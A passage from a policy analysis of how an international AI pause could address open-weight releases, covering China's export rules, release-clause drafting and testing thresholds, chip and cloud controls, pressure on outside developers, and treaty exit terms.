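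There is also a less reassuring explanation for the draft. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research organisation TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber ability as a strategic asset. An export rule fits that view, because it keeps the tools from foreigners while the government goes on using them. If Beijing were worried mainly about misuse, it would also want to keep the tools from criminals inside China.

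Biological or chemical misuse could cause a sharper reaction. Webster imagines that a demonstration, preferably in a laboratory, would capture leaders' attention. Even then, they might decide it was enough to require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or strengthen refusals. The October draft supports his doubt about a ban on weights. It would prohibit exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but none of the AI items that Akin lists concerns models that could help someone use those techniques.

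Webster also thinks Beijing has a reason to wait before restricting releases. If Chinese models are about six months behind, American companies will probably meet new dangers first, and officials can block or alter the next Chinese release after seeing what went wrong. Webster says a major incident could still lead them to stop the most advanced releases, as Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested. The July attack on Hugging Face was a warning of such an incident.

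A pause by the leading developers would remove this advantage. Once Chinese companies passed the level at which the others had paused, Beijing would get no early warning from more advanced models elsewhere, and any disaster would involve a Chinese model. Officials who have tolerated open releases because they trust that warning would then have much more reason to be careful.

Kotasthane and colleagues instead expect restrictions only after three commercial conditions are met: the industry has shrunk to a handful of companies that Beijing can coordinate, foreign developers have come to depend on Chinese cloud services, and cheap models have taken most of American firms' pricing power. They predict the first limits around late 2028. The October draft suggests that formal controls may come sooner, but with automatic licences they would have little effect on publication.

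### What each outcome would mean for a pause

The earlier estimates suggest that if the participants halted fully, Chinese companies might match the paused level after about seven months and pass it after about 14. The table shows how China's choice would affect how soon the public could download such models, assuming nobody elsewhere publishes them first.

| China's choice | Public models match the paused level | Public models pass it |
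|---|---|---|
| Joins the pause | After about two years, from the next closest developer | Later still |
| Stays out, delays open releases by six months | After 13 months | After 20 months |
| Stays out, blocks only releases above the paused level | After 7 months | When a developer elsewhere gets there |
| Stays out, keeps publishing | After 7 months | After 14 months |

The two-year figure is a rough 2025 estimate by MIRI's researchers. Even if China joined the agreement, Beijing might still want to let its companies publish any models they had legally trained, because this would preserve its offer to WAICO's members and draw customers away from American companies. It would therefore matter a good deal whether the agreement limited releases, even with China in it.

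If China stayed out of the pause but limited releases for its own reasons, participants would get part of what they wanted without a treaty. Kotasthane and colleagues think gradual limits are most likely, such as a six-month delay or free publication of small models only. Alibaba already does something similar. TechNode reported that, weeks after declining to publish the weights of its November flagship model, the company published Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters. A delay would give defenders more time to repair software, and a ban would also deprive other outside developers of a strong model to build on.

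Such a limit would do much less about lost customers, because Chinese companies could still sell cheap hosted access abroad. Kotasthane and colleagues point out that China never restricted exports of solar panels, since it profited from selling them everywhere. The October draft would restrict 12 solar production technologies but not the panels. China would follow the same pattern if it restricted weights, the technology, but not hosted access, the product.

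A Chinese limit would also leave the race between states unchanged, except that outsiders could no longer test China's best models. Participants could easily see whether Chinese companies had stopped publishing, but China could lift the limit at any time. It has also promised to ease technology exports for cooperation among WAICO members. If those exports came to include the weights of restricted models, many governments would hold copies, and one leak would make the weights public.

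If China stayed out and kept publishing open-weight models, the pause would face all the pressures its critics describe. Up to the paused level of capability, Beijing would have little reason to intervene, because Americans would already have equally strong models and free alternatives would win Chinese companies customers and goodwill. Above that level, Chinese companies would have a lead worth selling, and officials would have lost their advance warning. China therefore seems more likely to publish models up to the paused level than beyond it. This is a guess about incentives, and a government that wanted to ruin the American companies' business might publish anyway.

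No Chinese rule would bind Mistral, Meta or a university consortium in Switzerland. Kotasthane and colleagues expect laboratories elsewhere to fill the gap if China stopped releasing the weights of its best models, though they are unsure whether this would take a few months or 12 to 18 months. Those laboratories could start from the Chinese models already in circulation.

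## How a commitment on releases could be written and enforced

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. If the guardrails included a release commitment, the drafters would have to decide whom it bound, which models it covered, what to do about weights already online, who would test new models, and when it would end.

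### Whom and what a release clause would cover

A treaty binds states, so each participant would need its own law to control developers, including those that publish through a foreign subsidiary. American chip controls deal with foreign subsidiaries by covering any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A release law could copy that wording. It would also have to cover people who publish a modified version of someone else's model.

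Any likely list of members would leave some developers outside the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which considers how a cap on training compute might end, assumes that China and the NATO countries would sign it. Those members could bind Moonshot, Meta and Mistral, but not developers in Switzerland, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, three countries with projects that train or adapt open-weight models.

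The drafters could define a dangerous model by its training compute, its test results or its distance from the frontier. A compute threshold is the easiest to apply, because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts. But it can miss dangerous models. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in China's draft export rules would cover no Chinese model, not even GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing working attacks.

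Limits based on test results are closer to what worries governments. Finke thinks limits based on capability could in principle capture the risks directly, but says nobody has yet defined capability levels that would hold up against developers trying to get round them. A developer also learns the result only after paying for the training, and then has a strong reason to dispute it.

A rule based on distance from the frontier would let developers publish models that are far enough behind the best ones. During a halt, the rule's effect would depend on whether it measured this distance in months or in test scores. If a model had to be twelve months behind, every participant could publish its best model a year into the halt, because the frontier would not have moved. If it had to be a set number of points behind, participants could not publish their best models until somebody trained a better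 one.

The distance is also hard to measure. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, while the American government estimated it was about four months behind the leaders in cyber tasks. A rule requiring a six-month gap would allow GLM-5.3 under the first estimate and forbid it under the second. There is also no agreed number to put in the rule. The people in Washington who told Qian they wanted a larger lead had no clear answer when she asked how large.

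No one can recall weights that are already public, so the commitment would have to exempt them. The exemption should be a closed list of named models. If it covered any public weights, a company in a participating country could have a partner in a non-signatory country publish its weights, then treat them as exempt. Modified versions of listed models should count as new models, because otherwise anyone could turn K3 into a much stronger system and publish that. Companies would also hurry to publish before the list closed, so participants would probably need a temporary freeze on large releases while they negotiated.

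DeepSeek's release policy shows how far a company might go by itself to arrange tests. The staff committee that approves releases can invite outside experts when necessary, according to 刘. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek also commissioned an independent assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Concordia published it on 25 November. The version number suggests that the model dates from 13 August, so the assessment probably came out about three months later. Under a release clause, the testers would have to finish before the model was published.

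Testing by another country creates a security problem. If Moonshot sent a new model to Washington and it passed, Moonshot would lose little, because the weights would soon be public. But if it failed, the US government would have a copy of a model too dangerous to publish. Foreign testers could instead work on the developer's machines, but then each side would have to let the other's officials into its laboratories.

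### A borderline release

Suppose China and the NATO countries adopted the following clause, which borrows DeepSeek's method of comparing a new model with public ones:

> Each participant shall prevent developers under its control from publishing the weights of a covered model until the joint testers approve it. A covered model is any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The testers shall fine-tune the model for harmful uses with 10^22 FLOP and approve it if it still scores below the reference model on every agreed test. The reference model for each test is the strongest one on the list of exempt weights.

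A French company might download a listed Chinese model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, use another 3 × 10^24 to improve its programming, and want to publish the result. It would be unclear whether the clause covers this model, because the company's own training is well under the limit but the total, 1.1 × 10^25, is just over it. Adding "including the training of every model from which the developer built it" would solve this, at least while the history of the base model is known.

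Under that wording, the model goes to the testers. One of the agreed tests is ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome. The reference model, GLM-5.3, scores 54 percent. The French model scores 49 percent as submitted. The testers then fine-tune it, which takes about a week on sixteen H100s. After that it scores 58 percent and fails, because its score is higher than the reference model's.

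The company objects that the testers fine-tuned its model but not the reference model, GLM-5.3, which a criminal could fine-tune just as easily. The testers then fine-tune GLM-5.3 in the same way, and its score rises to 62 percent. On this comparison the French model gives attackers nothing they could not already get, so it passes. The clause should therefore require the same fine-tuning for both models.

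The two scores are very close, however. Four points on a test of 41 flaws is fewer than two flaws. If each flaw were simply a success or a failure, and the 41 were a random sample of the flaws that attackers might use, the standard error of a score p on n flaws would be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/41) ≈ 0.077,

or nearly eight points. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so this is only a rough guide. To bring the error down to two points, testers would need about 600 flaws, and they would have to keep them secret so that no model had seen them in training. With the tests that exist today, many decisions would depend on who gets the benefit of the doubt. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, the French model stays private, and if the testers must prove that it is dangerous, the company can publish it.

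Suppose a company in a non-signatory country publishes a model that scores 70 percent while the testers are still working. If the list of reference models is fixed, the French company must keep its model private although anyone can download a stronger one. If the strongest public model automatically becomes the reference, participants can publish anything weaker than the new model, so each stronger outside release loosens the rule. A vote among participants on each change would avoid both results, but it would be slow, and Beijing or Washington could block any change.

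### Checking training and checking releases

An illegal training run is hard to detect but takes a long time. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about 23 days for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train the largest Chinese models of October. An inspector who became suspicious in the second week could still stop the run before the model was finished.

Uploading K3's files takes about three and a half hours on a connection of one gigabit a second. Users on a popular site would notice the release almost at once, but there could be thousands of copies by the time officials had met to discuss it. Violations are therefore easier to prove for releases than for training, but the proof comes too late to prevent the harm.

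If a developer or its government reported false test results before releasing a model's weights, researchers anywhere could download the model, repeat the tests and expose the false report. This would come too late for that model, but it would discourage a company that expected to need approval again, and it would give the other participants a reason to demand inspectors before the next release.

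Leaks would be the most awkward cases. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, somebody put the files on a public file-sharing network. A government that wanted to break a release commitment could arrange a similar leak and blame hackers. Testers who had kept a copy of the model could usually show whose it was, but not who uploaded it. Fine-tuning leaves most of the weights close to their original values, so testers could usually identify the model even after some modification.

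A clause could treat every leak as a violation, whatever its cause. Companies would then protect their weights better, but a rival's spies could steal a model and publish it to get the victim punished. A more workable rule would set security standards for covered models, let the other participants check compliance, and punish companies that ignored the standards. An unexplained leak from a company that had met the standards would lead to an investigation and stricter security.

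Because nobody can undo a release, enforcement has to prevent or deter it. Inspections and the threat of ending the agreement could do this among participants. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if nobody can physically shut down another country's AI development. A developer outside the agreement has made no promise, so publishing a model would not damage its reputation for honesty, and participants would need other ways to influence it.

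### What American law can reach

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in facilities built around American chips, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. It exempted models whose weights were already public. The United States did not enforce the rule while it was in place.

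The exemption gave Chinese companies a reason to publish their weights. On paper, a company that trained a strong model on Nvidia chips needed American permission to export it if it kept the weights private, but not if it published them. Cheung and Wang report that legal scholars in China consider uploading weights to Hugging Face to be publication under American law, so that Chinese models can spread around the world without the United States being able to stop them.

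In May 2025, two days before the rule was due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, but left the text in the regulations. Many accounts say that the Trump administration rescinded the rule then. The department formally rescinded it only in mid-November 2026, in its rule on remote access to chips, which describes the 2025 rule as never enforced, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The November rule takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it, which had not happened by 18 November. WilmerHale's summary of it covers chips, servers and rented computing power, and mentions no new control on weights.

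The government can act quickly against American developers. The June letter that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required a licence before any foreigner could use them. A similar letter could presumably stop an American company from publishing a model, since publication would make it available to every foreigner. The company could reply that export law exempts published material, and a court might have to decide whether the exemption covers material that is about to be published. A release commitment would be much less vulnerable to legal challenge if an act of Congress supported it.

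American law can reach a foreign developer only through things Americans control, mainly chips, cloud services and access to the American market. Even the chip controls have a legal weakness. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. If a court found that the department had exceeded its powers in November, Chinese companies could go back to renting American chips abroad.

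### Pressure on outside developers

Participants could try six kinds of pressure or persuasion.

| Measure | Effect on an outside release |
|---|---|
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Delay it by slowing training |
| Sanctions on the developer | Punish it and may deter the next one |
| Rules for model-hosting sites and cloud companies | Slow its spread |
| Bans on domestic use | Reduce lawful use in participating countries |
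| Trade pressure on the developer's government | Could stop it if that government can control the developer |
| Access to participants' models or chips | Could stop it if the developer accepts the offer |

The November rule is the strongest recent limit on computing. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* says the department wants to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran or 19 other places. Data centres that already provide more than that have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. The rule also applies to data centres run by American companies.

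At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about ten months to reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a Chinese company would have difficulty training a new flagship below the limit. The same chips could do 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning in under four hours. The rule can therefore delay the release of large new models, but it does little to stop anyone from improving a model that is already public.

Restricting access to American chips also has drawbacks. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told NPR that it would slow innovation at Chinese AI companies and give Chinese chipmakers the whole domestic market. Pak (2026) reports in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia. As that changes, American chips will lose value as a bargaining tool. A restriction already in force also gives developers no reason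 to hold back a particular model, since they lose the chips whether they publish or not.

Chip exports could influence releases more directly if buyers had to make promises about weights. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, on nine conditions. One is that cloud companies receiving the chips commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. A future licence could bar a Chinese developer from publishing any model above a stated level that it trained on the chips, with further supplies cut off if it did. The developer could still train on Chinese chips and publish the result, so it would have reason to accept the condition only while American chips were clearly better. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only older American chips.

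Sanctions mostly come too late. Suppliers need a licence to send goods under American export controls to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight company over distillation by mid-October. But it had listed Z.ai in January 2025 for other reasons, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing may have made training more expensive, but it evidently did not deter Z.ai from publishing. The threat of listing might have more effect on Alibaba or Xiaomi, which have large businesses abroad to lose.

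Participants have more power over the places where people download and run models. Hugging Face is based in the United States, where a law could require it to remove a model within hours. Copies would stay on Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope and on file-sharing networks, so a determined user would still find one. Casual users would have more trouble, and quick removal could give defenders some extra days.

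Cloud companies matter more than download sites because few people can run a model like K3 on their own hardware. The Trump administration has considered imposing security duties and legal liability on American companies that host Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, warned that rules strict enough to drive away the large cloud companies would push start-ups to "sketchier providers". Those providers would be less likely to report misuse. A duty to verify customers and watch for dangerous requests would probably work better than a ban on hosting, because it would keep most users with hosts that governments can supervise. A criminal group that rented a server under a false name could still run the model.

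Banning domestic use of open-weight models would help paused companies keep customers but would not address the models' dangerous capabilities. A source close to the government told Axios that Washington was already making Chinese models less attractive through procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies that use them. If this continued during a pause, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose fewer American customers, which would make the pause easier to sustain. Customers in Brazil or Indonesia could still switch to the free models. Under a ban, hospitals and software companies would lose a tool that Hugging Face considers better than commercial models for cyber defence.

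Pressure on a government could stop a release, but only if that government can control its developers, as China's can. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing agreement that would leave it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual agreement. This approach could work well for a release commitment, because Beijing would give up publishing model weights, which it values but can partly replace with hosted services, and would get equal treatment in return.

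Beijing can also apply pressure. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip controls. China could also bring back its restrictions on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the two countries' trade truce has a January deadline. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said it was very important for China to stop the series of new US export controls. That suggests an offer to relax them could win concessions from Beijing, though the outcome would be much less certain if Washington imposed more.

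Smaller countries would find it harder to resist trade pressure. The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the new chip rule. Participants in a pause could make the same threat to a country that let its developers publish models above the paused level. If China had joined, few countries could afford to lose both the American and Chinese markets. But participants might hesitate to punish a friendly country such as Switzerland over a model published by one of its universities, and the threat would be useless against an anonymous uploader.

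Participants could also offer access to their best models, for use in hospitals, banks and security agencies, to governments that kept their companies from publishing models above the paused level. The June letter to Anthropic damaged this offer. French president Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that the ability to switch off access overnight would harm both the countries that relied on American AI and the companies that sold it. Access to Fable returned after about three weeks, but a government that remembered the episode might prefer open weights because nobody could cut off its access to them.

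The offer would also lose value during a full halt, as the participants' lead shrank. By the earlier estimate, outside developers might match their models after about seven months and would then gain nothing from access. Participants would therefore have to make the offer early and attach it to a lasting promise.

For a company such as Moonshot, which lacks the computing power to serve its customers, chips and hosting could be a better inducement. American cloud companies could run its models under contract and share the revenue, as Moonshot already asks outside hosts to do. Only a few known companies would then hold the weights. This would cost participants money and help a rival compete with their own laboratories, so Congress would be hard to persuade.

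### When an outside model reaches the paused level

Since none of these measures is certain to stop an outside release, an agreement needs rules for what happens if an outside model nears or passes the participants' level. Finke studied eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements, on arms and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly provide for a state that wants to leave early.

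Finke recommends a five-year term for a treaty capping training compute. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions under which the participants could raise the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider harm to society. If the participants could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any participant could leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

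Finke includes the right to leave largely because a non-signatory might develop frontier AI, and would omit it if no such country existed. Without the clause, leaving would be difficult. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it. They can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only under narrow conditions, though Finke thinks these might be met if an outside state had a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

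The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, shows how an outside threat can end an agreement. The United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush had said that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, threats from parties that had never signed it. Withdrawals can also be disputed. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, and many other members still do not recognise its departure.

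Finke bases the four-month notice period on the time an outsider would need to build a data centre for a training run at the cap, since the fastest builders have so far needed about four months for a frontier facility. This reasoning fits a state that starts from nothing. But an outside developer that already has chips can publish a strong model without any visible construction, so the notice period also has to account for how quickly outside releases are likely to come.

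The next table uses the earlier estimate that, under a full halt, outside developers match the paused level after seven months and pass it after 14. It assumes that participants need three months to train a better model once they are free to do so.

| Participants give notice | May train again | Have a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Month 7, when outsiders match them | Month 11 | Month 14 |
| Month 10 | Month 14 | Month 17 |
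| Month 14, when outsiders pass them | Month 18 | Month 21 |

Participants who waited until outsiders had passed them to give notice of withdrawal would spend about seven months behind. To avoid that, they would have to give notice as soon as an outside model matched theirs, before it was clear whether outsiders could go further. If outsiders then stalled for lack of better models to copy, the participants would have ended the pause unnecessarily. A shorter notice period would let them wait longer, but would also make it easier to leave on a pretext.

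Published weights make such an exit clause easier to apply. Finke rates the "extraordinary events" condition low on verifiability, because states can disagree about whether such an event has occurred. If the clause referred to a published model that scored above a stated level on agreed tests, every participant could download the model and check its score. If a rival kept its best model secret, participants would be left to argue over intelligence reports. The clause would need separate rules for such rivals, and participants who relied only on published models might react too late.

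Raising the cap would often be better than leaving. The participants would keep their inspectors, their testers and the release commitment, and would give up only part of the delay. By the rule of thumb from the Institute for Progress's figures, a cap four times higher would let them move about six and a half months ahead. Finke also imagines the limit rising in steps. If the participants sold the better models that each step allowed, outside developers could distil them, so the participants could restrict the new models to safety research and defence for the first months. Raising the cap would need everyone's agreement, including China's if it had joined, and a participant that had fallen behind the others might refuse.

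Participants could also leave the cap where it is and use their best models to repair software before outsiders catch up. When testers found that an outside model was a few months behind, governments could give more defenders access to the best models and pay for urgent repairs. This would do nothing about a rival that passed the paused level.

Outside releases could also distort the conditions for ending a pause. One possible condition is that AI has caused few serious incidents for some time. The AI Risk Repository counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If criminals used outside models during a pause, the number might stay high and keep the cap in place, even if the participants' models had become safer. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause incidents deliberately. The organisation judging the condition would have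 to trace each incident to a model, which is difficult when users run modified copies on their own machines.

The release commitment should probably last longer than the cap on training. If both ended on the same day, companies could publish everything they had held back, and developers who expected the end could prepare large training runs to start the next day, a danger Finke sees in any fixed time limit. Once the cap rises, participants will also train stronger models, whose weights would do more harm if published than those of the models they had during the pause. A later end date for the release commitment would let participants resume training and still test each model before anyone published it.
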